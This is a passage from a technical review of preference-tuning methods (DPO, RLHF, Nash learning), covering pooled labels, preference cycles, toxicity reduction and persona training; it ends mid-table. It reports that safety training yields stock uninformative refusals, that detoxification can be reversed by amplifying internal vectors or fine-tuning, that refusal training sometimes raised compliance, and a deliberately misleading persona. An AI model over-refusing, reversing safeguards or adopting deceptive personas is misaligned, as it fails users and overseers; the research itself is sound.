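The two results differ because pooling converts a lead in points into a share of labels, which cannot exceed 100%. With a five-point lead, A already wins almost every helpfulness label, so even an unlimited lead would raise its overall share only to 47.2%. This ceiling hardly matters when the leads are small. If A led by 0.5 on helpfulness and trailed by 0.2 on harmlessness, pooling would give A 51.9% of the labels and the weighted sum would give it 52.0%. If A were better on both goals, it would also win most of the pooled labels. The risk that the two methods disagree is therefore greatest when the goals conflict strongly.

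Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, describe the same problem for groups of users who want different things. Write $\Delta r_u$ for the score difference between two answers according to group $u$. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(\Delta r_u)\big] \neq \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_u[\Delta r_u]\big).$$

Pooled labels follow the left side. To find the policy that maximizes the average score, DPO would need labels that follow the right side.

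Switching to RLHF doesn't help if its single reward model learns from the same labels. That reward model and DPO's implicit reward both fit a 46.9% share with a score difference of about −0.125. At β = 0.1, the best policy for that difference divides the reference model's odds of A over B by about 3.5, whereas the weighted sum would have multiplied them by about 3,000. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) also find DPO and RLHF equivalent in their analysis of users who disagree, so both methods lose the same amount of average utility.

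More labels wouldn't help either. If A trailed B by 0.125 on both goals, A would again win 46.9% of the pooled labels, but this time B would be the better answer. No algorithm can distinguish the two cases from the pooled labels for this pair, though a developer who knows which goal each label is for can do so easily.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything, such as the annotator's identity or goal, that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. They proved that a single reward model trained on labels affected by hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats another answer drawn at random. The proof assumes unlimited labels and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

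Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the lowest point of the reward model's loss, the derivative with respect to each answer's score is zero. This condition works out as

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big],$$

where $z$ is an answer drawn from the ones that annotators compared. The right side rises whenever $r(y)$ rises, so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher score. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO's implicit reward.

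The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers are in the dataset. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups score three answers. One group gives them 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average, at 5. The first and second answers appear equally often in the dataset, and the third appears rarely. When the third makes up 2% of the answers, DPO ranks the second above the first. When it makes up 4%, DPO reverses that order, although the groups' scores have not changed. The first answer beats the third more often than the second does, so extra comparisons with the third raise the first answer's Borda count more than the second's.

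The Borda count can also favor an answer that nobody likes much. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups who judge summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have higher average scores, but medium ones win 50.3% of the labels against each of them, so DPO ranks medium summaries first.

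Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count tends to give extreme scores less influence than an average would. This is harmful when a minority badly needs something, but useful when a few people hold dangerous views. Pooling preferences is a problem for developers because it applies this rule without anyone having chosen it.

They also tested pooled labels on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which half the labels concern helpfulness and half concern harmlessness. They trained three reward models and gave each one pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into a harmful answer. They also measured how well each reward model predicted human judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

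| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled reward model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but scored the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between the goals and the way pooling resolves it. The comparison omits a weighted sum of the two single-goal reward models, so it can't show how much better separate signals would have done. It also measures the reward models' scores, not what a trained policy would write.

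Their remedy works even when nobody recorded the goals. The reward model learns a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. An answer that is very helpful but harmful gets a wide range, and a cautious developer can judge it by the low end. In the more successful of two versions, judging answers this way reduced the preference for harmful answers to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness.

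### Writing strict priority into the labels

A developer can avoid the pooling error by merging the goals before writing the labels. For example, the weighted sum above is +0.8, so the developer would label A the winner. DPO could then learn from that label like any other.

Strict priority is even easier to write into labels, because it doesn't require numerical scores. Xu and colleagues did this with SafeRLHF, a dataset with the same kinds of labels as PKU-SafeRLHF. If both answers were safe, they preferred the more helpful one. Otherwise they preferred the safer one. Applied to the lock question, their rule gives three labels:

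| Pair | Are both safe? | Deciding goal | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locksmith or refusal | Yes | Helpfulness | Locksmith |
| Locksmith or instructions | No | Harmlessness | Locksmith |
| Refusal or instructions | No | Harmlessness | Refusal |

The rule produces the hierarchy the developer wanted by ranking every safe answer above every unsafe one, then ranking safe answers by helpfulness and unsafe ones by harmlessness. A single score can represent this order as long as the judgments of which answer is safer are consistent with each other and with the safe-or-unsafe marks. DPO can therefore learn a fixed hierarchy without a separate reward model, contrary to the second half of the rule of thumb. Xu and colleagues trained both DPO and PPO on such labels.

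The labels don't record how large each trade-off is, though. The locksmith answer beats the refusal whether it scores 4 points higher on helpfulness or 0.1. Two unsafe answers get the same kind of label whether they are an insult and a milder insult or an insult and instructions for a serious crime. An otherwise excellent answer that annotators narrowly judge unsafe ranks below every bare refusal, so a borderline safety judgment can also have a large effect.

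Training also cannot recover these sizes from the labels. When one answer wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the score difference grows, so the labels put no upper limit on the difference. Its final size depends on other things, such as β and the length of training. A reward model trained on the merged labels has the same problem.

A developer that keeps only the merged labels also can't change priorities without asking annotators to start again. Suppose it later wants a version for professional locksmiths that puts helpfulness first. If it had kept the original judgments on each goal, a short program could produce the new labels. With separate reward models, the developer can change the weights and rerun the reinforcement learning without new labels. But a developer using DPO can also keep the original judgments, so this advantage comes from keeping the signals separate, not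 from RLHF itself.

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses DPO and treats each combination of a response pair and a goal as a separate question for the annotator, because a merged label doesn't show which goal a comparison was informative about. But annotation costs grow in proportion to the number of goals if annotators judge every pair on every goal. Paunova estimates that separate judgments cost two to three times as much as overall ones.

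A limit on average harm is harder to write into fixed labels. Whether the instructions should be preferred to the locksmith answer depends on λ, which depends on how much harm the policy is currently causing. A developer could label the pairs for one value of λ, but would have to measure the harm and relabel them each time λ changed.

### When majority labels form a cycle

Majority voting can produce labels that no score fits, even when every goal ranks the answers consistently. Suppose a user asks how to unblock a drain. Answer A gives directions for a strong chemical cleaner. Answer B is a long, careful guide to using a plunger and taking the pipe apart. Answer C is a single line suggesting boiling water. The three goals might rank them like this:

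| Goal | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | A | B | C |
| Harmlessness | B | C | A |
| Concision | C | A | B |

Suppose answers A, B and C are compared in pairs, and the answer that wins on two of three criteria wins the vote. A beats B on helpfulness and concision, B beats C on helpfulness and harmlessness, and C beats A on harmlessness and concision. These results form a Condorcet cycle. No score can match all three votes, because it would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$. A weighted sum can't produce such a cycle because it gives each answer a single number.

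If each pair appears equally often, a reward model minimizes its loss by giving all three answers the same score. It then predicts a 50% chance for every pair, and the loss stays at 0.693, where it started. RLHF has no difference in reward to optimize, and DPO can't lower its loss by changing the relative probabilities of the three answers. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Bradley-Terry reward models trained on cyclic preferences did about as well as random guessing.

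According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), a reward model can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Matching majorities is a weaker requirement than fitting the exact percentages, which can be impossible even without a cycle.

Cycles seem to be common when each of several criteria counts as a vote. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) ranked language models by measures such as accuracy, running time and output length, then compared each pair of models on three measures at a time, with one vote per measure. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. That figure overstates the practical problem, because a subject counted if even one of many combinations of measures and models produced a cycle.

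More relevant evidence comes from *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model compared answers to 100 prompts, each with its own checklist of criteria. When the model gave one overall verdict on the whole checklist, its preferences often formed cycles if there were enough answers to compare. Judging each item separately made cycles less common but didn't eliminate them. One answer can still beat all the others if a cycle involves only weaker answers, so Zhang, Yu and colleagues also counted the prompts that had no such winner. Separate judgments reduced that number too.

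### Methods for cyclic preferences

One group of methods replaces the score with a game between two policies. Nash learning from human feedback looks for the policy with the highest win rate against its strongest opponent. In the drain example, that policy writes each answer a third of the time, so no opponent can beat it more than half the time. If one answer beats all the others, as the refusal does in the lock example, the policy always writes that answer.

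Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning also has a better worst case when users disagree. They divide the best achievable average utility by the trained policy's average utility, so a lower ratio is better. The worst-case ratio depends on $\kappa$, which measures how sharply users' choices follow their utilities. For large $\kappa$, the ratio is about $\kappa/2$ under Nash learning, the lowest any method can guarantee when each user labels one pair. Under RLHF and DPO, it is at least about $\kappa$, and it can grow exponentially with $\kappa$ when the policy has to stay near the reference model. These worst cases don't show how much a typical developer would gain from Nash learning.

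Several practical methods, including self-play preference optimization (SPPO), iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO) and direct Nash optimization (DNO), aim for the same kind of policy. The practical version of DNO is close to online DPO. In each round, the policy generates several answers, a language model rates them alongside an answer from a stronger model, and the policy trains with the DPO loss on pairs whose ratings differ widely. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) found that three rounds raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0.

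That gain provides little evidence about cycles, because each answer receives a numerical rating, and numbers within one set of ratings can't form a cycle. GPT-4o also supplied both the training ratings and the final judgments, which could inflate the result. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the practical method lacks DNO's theoretical guarantees.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that repeated training can fail to converge when preferences really are cyclic, because the policy keeps shifting toward whichever answer beats the one it currently produces most often. Using less on-policy data or keeping the policy closer to a fixed reference model can stop this.

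Another approach keeps a separate preference model but lets it represent cycles. The General Preference Model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, gives each answer a vector instead of a single number. With two-dimensional vectors of length one, the preference for one answer over another can depend on the sine of the angle between their vectors. Three answers spaced evenly around a circle then form a cycle, with each preferred to the next by the same amount. This model was almost perfectly accurate on the cyclic preferences that the Bradley-Terry models failed to predict.

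Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out that a vector model of any fixed size can fail to represent an answer that beats every member of some cycle. They add an ordinary score to handle consistent rankings, so the preference becomes

$$s(y_i, y_j) = \big(r(y_i) - r(y_j)\big) + \mathbf{v}_i^{\top} \mathbf{W} \mathbf{v}_j,$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ are the answers' vectors and $\mathbf{W}$ is a matrix that reverses the sign of the second term when the answers swap places. The first term can put a safe answer above a whole cycle of worse ones. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, the combined model outperformed both of its components, but in the example that Huang and colleagues highlight, the gain was only 1.23%.

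A developer can also keep the criteria separate throughout. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021) introduced the Blackwell winner, a policy meant to do well against any opponent on every criterion at once. *Back to Blackwell* adapts the idea to language models with an algorithm called PROSPER. For each prompt, PROSPER finds the criterion on which the current policy does worst and trains the policy to improve on it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to compare PROSPER with a version that received one overall verdict on all the criteria together. Keeping the criteria separate raised the score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, from 44.2 to 49.2, but the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval fell slightly, from 38.2 to 37.6.

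Nash methods don't always require training the policy. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) samples 64 answers from an unchanged model and uses a preference model to find the best mixture of them. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, this raised a very small model's win rate from 34% to about 51%, compared with about 41% for Nash fine-tuning. However, the model has to write 64 answers for every prompt.

These methods are a poor fit for a developer who already has a fixed order of priority among the goals. If the chemical cleaner in the drain example is unsafe, strict priority for harmlessness selects the careful guide, the more helpful of the two safe answers. The Nash policy would recommend the cleaner a third of the time, because harmlessness counts as one vote among three.

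## Experiments with one target: fewer harmful outputs or a different tone

A developer with one goal avoids the problems of pooled labels and of votes between goals, because every label is based on the same criterion. The rule of thumb is that DPO is enough in this case. In most experiments with a single target, DPO moved the model toward the target, but it often worsened a quality that the labels didn't measure. In one experiment, it moved the model away from the target.

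### Safety alone and helpfulness alone

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on a fine-tuned Llama 3 model, once for safety alone and once for helpfulness alone. The safety prompts came from SafeRLHF and the helpfulness prompts from HelpSteer2.

| Training | Harmless answers | Win rate on helpfulness |
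|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO for safety | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| DPO for helpfulness | 30.0% | 68.3% |

The SFT model is the baseline for the win rate, so it scores 50%.

Safety training cut the share of harmful answers from 53% to 10%, and helpfulness training raised the win rate by 18 points. But each run left the model worse than the SFT model on the other goal.

Huang and colleagues attribute the loss of helpfulness to stock refusals that contain little information. When they sampled answers to the safety prompts, more than 30% received the lowest helpfulness score, 1 out of 5. In the lock example, a bare refusal and directions to a locksmith are both safe. Labels that record only safety do not favor the locksmith answer, and a stock refusal is easier to learn because it fits almost any dangerous request.

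These runs don't include RLHF, but a reward model trained on the same labels would also fail to measure helpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model only on harmlessness labels, and it predicted helpfulness judgments no better than chance. If a policy maximizes such a score, only the divergence penalty can keep it helpful.

"Fewer harmful answers" is a single goal only if the developer doesn't care how the model avoids harm. Most developers do care, so they have a second goal they haven't written down.

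### Toxic language

Toxicity is a narrower target. It covers insults, profanity, threats and other abusive wording, which a model can usually avoid without refusing to answer. Researchers have studied it with DPO since early 2024.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters). They took sentences from Wikipedia as prompts and generated two continuations for each. The preferred continuation was ordinary GPT-2 output. For the rejected one, they used a classifier to steer GPT-2 toward toxic text. This gave them 24,576 pairs without human labels, and training converged after about 6,000 of them.

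They then tested the model on 1,199 prompts that tend to draw extremely toxic continuations. Perspective API, an automated tool, estimated the probability that a reader would find each continuation toxic, and the average fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose slightly from 21.7 to 23.3.

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used the same English pairs to train six larger models, then tested the models in 17 languages. Each model wrote 25 short continuations per prompt. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B. The larger models probably improved less because Li and colleagues trained under 2% of those models' parameters to save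 memory.

Earlier research found that training a model in one language to refuse malicious requests carries over poorly to other languages. Training it to avoid toxic wording seems to carry over more easily. But this training also raised Llama 3's perplexity from 16.3 to 19.9 and made its continuations more repetitive.

In a follow-up, *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) found worse side effects. Models became less fluent outside English and often stopped replying in the language of the prompt. For example, after English training, Llama 3.1's continuation of one German prompt was no longer toxic or in German.

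The follow-up also compares DPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which most single-goal experiments don't do. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried SFT on a separate dataset of non-toxic comments and on the preferred continuations from the DPO pairs, but only DPO reduced toxicity. In the second case both methods used the same good examples, so DPO's advantage must come from the rejected continuations and the way its loss uses them. That makes sense, because a model trained only on polite text about Wikipedia topics learns little about what to avoid when a prompt invites abuse.

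Comparisons with RLHF are rarer. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists results for several methods on GPT-2 Large:

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Chance of a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Variety of word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.6 | 0.87 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 21.6 | 0.76 |

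DPO did slightly better on the target, and PPO produced more predictable text with a little more variety. The table doesn't show whether PPO and DPO were trained on the same data, so the differences may not come from the algorithms. Still, nothing in it suggests that a developer needs reinforcement learning to reduce toxicity.

### How deep the change goes

Lee and colleagues also looked inside GPT-2 to see how DPO had made it less toxic. They found vectors in the network that make toxic words more likely when active. DPO left those vectors almost unchanged, but the many tiny changes it made elsewhere together stopped them from becoming active.

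The model could therefore still write toxic text. Lee and colleagues took seven of the vectors that control when the toxic vectors activate and multiplied them by ten. Without further training, toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about where it had started.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on four models and found that quieter toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. Most of the reduction came from small shifts spread across the whole network. About half of the neurons moved away from toxicity and almost as many moved toward it, and the net effect slightly favored less toxic text.

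Their figures also show that the results from GPT-2 understated the side effects. The last column below converts their log perplexities into percentage increases.

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 28% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 112% |

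Toxicity fell by roughly half or more in every model, but Llama's perplexity on ordinary text more than doubled. The overlap between the model's continuations and real Wikipedia text, another measure of quality, barely changed.

Yang and colleagues also reduced toxicity without training by adjusting neuron activations while the model generated text. On Mistral, one setting reduced toxicity to 0.125, compared with 0.191 for DPO, and barely changed perplexity, though overlap with Wikipedia text fell from 0.221 to 0.202. For a target this narrow, other methods may work better than DPO or RLHF.

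Shallow changes matter most when other people can retrain the model, as they can when its weights are public. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, report that a little fine-tuning undoes detoxification with DPO. Their method uses the same kind of preference pairs, but trains the model's internal representation of toxic text to look like that of harmless text. On GPT-2 Small, it reduced toxicity to 0.096, compared with 0.151 for DPO, and held up better when they tried to reverse it. Like DPO, it doesn't use a reward model, so this weakness can be reduced without RLHF.

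### How training a model to refuse can make it comply

The DPO loss can fall while both answers in a pair become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the preferred answer's probability. Probabilities sum to one, so some other answer must become more likely. The displacement is benign if that answer is about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it is much worse, for example because it means the opposite.

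The first experiment produced the effect in about the simplest setting possible. A prompt asks whether the model would say a certain statement, the model replies with one word, and DPO trains it on a single pair in which "No" is preferred to "Never". In OLMo-1B, a small open model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01. Within five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average.

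A made-up example shows how this can happen. A language model represents its current state as a list of numbers, and it has another list for each word in its vocabulary. To score a word, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Higher scores mean higher probabilities. Suppose each list has only two entries, and a word's first entry measures how negative it is and its second how plain it is. The model's state starts at (0.2, 1).

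| Word | Its numbers | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (3, 1) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 57% | 43% |
| Never | (4, 0) | 0.8 | 0.0 | 26% | 13% |
| Yes | (−3, 1) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 17% | 43% |

To favor "No" over "Never", DPO moves the state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, 1). A step of 0.2 takes the state to (0, 1.2). "No" now leads "Never" by 1.2 points instead of 0.8, so the loss has fallen and training appears to be working, even though "No" has become less likely and "Yes" is now just as likely.

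"No" and "Never" are both negative, so the subtraction cancels most of what they have in common. Since "Never" is the more negative word, the remaining difference points away from negation. With "No" preferred over "Yes", the direction would have been (6, 0), straight toward negation. Real training also adjusts the numbers for each word, which the example leaves out, but Razin and colleagues prove that the same subtraction determines which other words gain the most.

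The worst of the effect was temporary in OLMo-1B. By the 25th step, most of the probability had moved from "Yes" to a lower-case "no", which is harmless.

For longer answers, the model's states matter as well as its word lists. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the model's internal states as it goes through the preferred answer, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, which they call CHES:

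$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2.$$

The first term is large when the two sums point in the same direction. The second term subtracts the preferred answer's similarity to itself. A higher score predicts a larger drop in the preferred answer's probability.

To test this, they sorted pairs from UltraFeedback, a general dataset of chat preferences, by their scores and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. The higher a group's scores, the more probability the preferred answers lost. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred answers became more likely, as a developer would want. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect. The effect depends on whether the model represents the two answers similarly, which a reader can't always judge from the text.

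They then tried a realistic safety task, in which each model wrote two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both or neither were refusals, a general-purpose reward model chose the preferred answer. They then used DPO to train each model on its own pairs.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
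|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |

These refusal rates are for the requests used in training, and the rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. The models became much more willing to comply, although the only goal of training was to make them refuse.

The cause was again too little contrast between the paired answers. The models already refused most unsafe requests, so for more than 70% of requests both answers were refusals. Training on such a pair makes one refusal less likely and does little to keep the other likely, and some of the lost probability goes to compliant answers. Pairs of two compliant answers did similar damage when Razin and colleagues trained on them separately.

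The results were similar when ties were broken at random, which suggests that they weren't caused by the tie-breaking reward model adding a second goal. That model scored general quality and may have favored the more accommodating refusal. Fresh data didn't help either. Each model wrote its own answers just before training, so the pairs were about as close to on-policy as a fixed dataset can be.

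Filtering worked much better. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. That left fewer than 20 of about 370 pairs, yet refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more brought the problem back. The filter mostly selected pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer, from which a model can learn what refusing means.

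Adding an SFT term to the loss directly rewards the model for making preferred answers more likely. This stopped the drop in refusals but raised them less than filtering did. Refusals also didn't drop when the pairs were built from human-labelled answers, with one refusal and one compliant answer in each pair.

The size of the drop may be unusual. Razin and colleagues chose the largest learning rate that kept training stable, which makes large side effects more likely, and they note that displacement is probably benign in much ordinary preference training. They did not run RLHF on the same pairs. RLHF scores answers the policy generates during training, so a reward model that had learned to score refusals highly would give low scores to a policy that began to comply. It is an open question whether a reward model could learn this from data in which most pairs contain two refusals.

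*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a DPO step on one pair also raises the probability of answers similar in meaning to the preferred one. In a large dataset, these effects from different pairs can interfere with each other. This might be another reason a preferred answer's probability falls, even when it differs clearly from the rejected answer in its pair.

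*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the loss instead, replacing the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. The new loss reduced displacement and matched DPO on standard benchmarks. It meets a condition that the paper proves necessary, but does not prove sufficient, for preventing displacement.

According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several studies attribute displacement to pairs of similar responses, although they measure similarity differently. The paper adds that displacement is especially harmful in mathematics and reasoning. Few answers to a math problem are correct, so probability that shifts away from the correct answer usually goes to a wrong one.

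### A friendlier tone

Tone is the textbook use of DPO, but the best-known demonstrations provide less evidence than one might expect.

OpenAI's demonstration used a fictional company with a cheerful support assistant. GPT-4.1 mini expanded ten customer questions into 500, then answered each one twice, once with instructions to be "outrageously friendly" and once with instructions to be terse and without empathy. OpenAI used 400 of the resulting pairs for training, 50 for validation and 50 for the final test. Training made two passes over the data with a β of 0.1.

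A larger model, GPT-4.1, graded the replies for energy and friendliness from 0 to 4. A score of 2 means the reply is pleasant but not obviously enthusiastic, and a 3 requires a visible sign of enthusiasm, such as an exclamation mark or an emoji. The average score rose by 0.45, from 2.525 to just under 3.

DPO clearly changed the tone, but the demonstration doesn't show that DPO was the best way to change it. The same model wrote the friendly half of the training data when given a single instruction, so a developer could put that instruction in the system prompt instead of training the model. OpenAI doesn't report how that would score, and it doesn't compare DPO with RLHF or with SFT on the friendly replies. It also skips the SFT stage that its own guide recommends before DPO. The test questions were variations on the same ten questions as the training data, so the results don't show how well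 the tone carries over to other topics.

The grading covered only tone, although the content of the replies could change as well. In the one sample that OpenAI prints, a customer asks whether a package still in processing can be sent by faster delivery. The original model's reply is that this depends on the store's policies. The trained model's reply is that there is "a good chance", and it includes an offer to check the order. The second reply is friendlier, but it may promise something the store can't provide.

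Microsoft's *DPO Fine-Tuning the Adventure Works Trail Guide* is a similar exercise for developers. It aims to use 275 pairs to train a hiking assistant that gives sound advice in a condescending tone to be respectful. Before training, GPT-4.1 mini has an appropriate tone in 38% of its answers, compared with 72% for the larger GPT-4.1.

The exercise leaves the result after training for the learner to fill in, so it provides no evidence that DPO closes the gap. Running the code wouldn't show whether it does, because the evaluation measures coherence, fluency and whether answers match the reference text, but not tone, and it draws its questions from the training file.

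### Whole personas

Research on personas includes some of the comparisons that the tone demonstrations lack. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to adopt 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately malicious ones.

Each persona starts with a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as a promise to use humor even on serious topics. A larger teacher model is given the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then uses the teacher's answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Maiya and colleagues added a small SFT term and an extra divergence penalty to the loss.

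In a further stage, the model writes about its own character and talks to itself, and is then trained on the resulting 12,000 texts with supervised fine-tuning. The results of the whole process therefore can't be attributed to DPO alone.

To separate the stages, Maiya and colleagues let the original model answer a question in its usual neutral voice, then had the trained model continue after the prompt "Tell me more." A classifier predicted the persona from the continuation. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

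| Model | DPO only | DPO and the further stage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

DPO alone usually kept the model in character, and supervised training on the model's own writing made the persona more stable.

The tone demonstrations did not compare training with prompting, but in another test prompting did worse. Maiya and colleagues told the models to stop role-playing and answer as themselves. Models given a persona only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while the trained models mostly stayed in character. A judge model also rated the fully trained models more coherent than the prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma. The judge was also the teacher model, so it may have favored answers that resemble its own.

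So there is a reason to train a persona instead of prompting for it, at least when users might try to break it. It's unclear whether DPO is the best way to train one. Maiya and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could replace the DPO stage, but they didn't try it.

They also report that training had little effect on general ability, except for the malicious persona, whose constitution calls for misleading answers. This slightly understates the changes with other personas. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, Qwen fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with one devoted to human flourishing. These two Qwen models gained more than 10 points on a test of common-sense reasoning. Llama changed less, and Gemma improved slightly on TruthfulQA, so there is no consistent pattern. A developer who measured only warmth would have missed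 Qwen's drop on TruthfulQA.

### What makes a goal behave as a single axis

A single-axis goal can combine several traits. The loving persona, for example, is gentle, supportive and patient, and each persona's constitution contains about ten statements. DPO can still treat these traits as one goal because the teacher's answers display them together and the original model's answers lack them. The conflicts that the rule of thumb describes would arise only if the criteria favored different answers.

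Qualities that nobody labels matter as much as the labeled ones, because a goal is effectively a single target when a model can improve on it without getting worse at anything else the developer cares about. Reducing toxicity comes close to this, since a model can usually say the same thing without the insults, but increasing refusals does not, since a refusal withholds the content. A developer can check for this before training by asking whether the preferred answers would still be preferred if annotators judged them on accuracy or usefulness instead.

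The trail guide fails this check. Microsoft describes its assistant's knowledge as correct and only its tone as wrong. But when a moderate hiker asks about an exposed ridge, the preferred answer is that the route is achievable with preparation, while the rejected answer is to stick to easier trails. These answers differ in safety advice as well as tone. The DPO loss doesn't separate the two differences, so the assistant could learn to be more encouraging about dangerous routes. A reward model trained on the same pair would have the same problem. A better rejected answer would give the preferred answer's advice rudely.

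Pairs that differ only in the target are easier to make by rewriting an answer than by generating two separately. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), the model rewrites its own toxic sentences, and DPO trains it to prefer the new versions to the originals. Rewriting keeps most of the content fixed, but it also makes the two answers more alike, which could bring back likelihood displacement. The answers should therefore differ strongly on the target and match on everything else. Since similar wording is a poor predictor of displacement, a developer should also track the probability of the preferred answers during training and, if that probability falls, check what the model writes.

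The target also has to be detectable in the answer. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) compared labelling DPO pairs with a classifier that read the text and with small probes that read the model's internal activations. According to the paper, the probes were not expected to do better, because toxicity is easy to detect in the text itself. Friendliness is similarly easy to detect. Honesty is harder, because a confident false answer can look just like a true one, and a judge who can't tell them apart may reward confidence.

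A developer whose safety goal fails these checks may not need RLHF. They can add pairs in which a safe, useful answer ranks above a bare refusal, and pairs in which a full answer to a harmless question ranks above an unnecessary refusal. The labels then cover two goals, safety and helpfulness, whether the developer trains with DPO or RLHF.

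## Direct comparisons of DPO and PPO on the same preference data

To compare DPO and PPO fairly, researchers have to give both methods the same starting model and the same labels. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, with labels that cover two goals: following instructions well and avoiding harmful answers. They started from LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, after SFT on ordinary instructions. Their preference data combined 9,686 examples of ordinary instructions with 10,796 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with one safe and one unsafe answer. DPO used this mixture directly, while PPO used a single reward model trained on it.

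### Harmful answers and false refusals

The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each model answered instead of refusing. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, judged the responses. The models sampled at temperature 1.0, which leaves their probabilities unmodified.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
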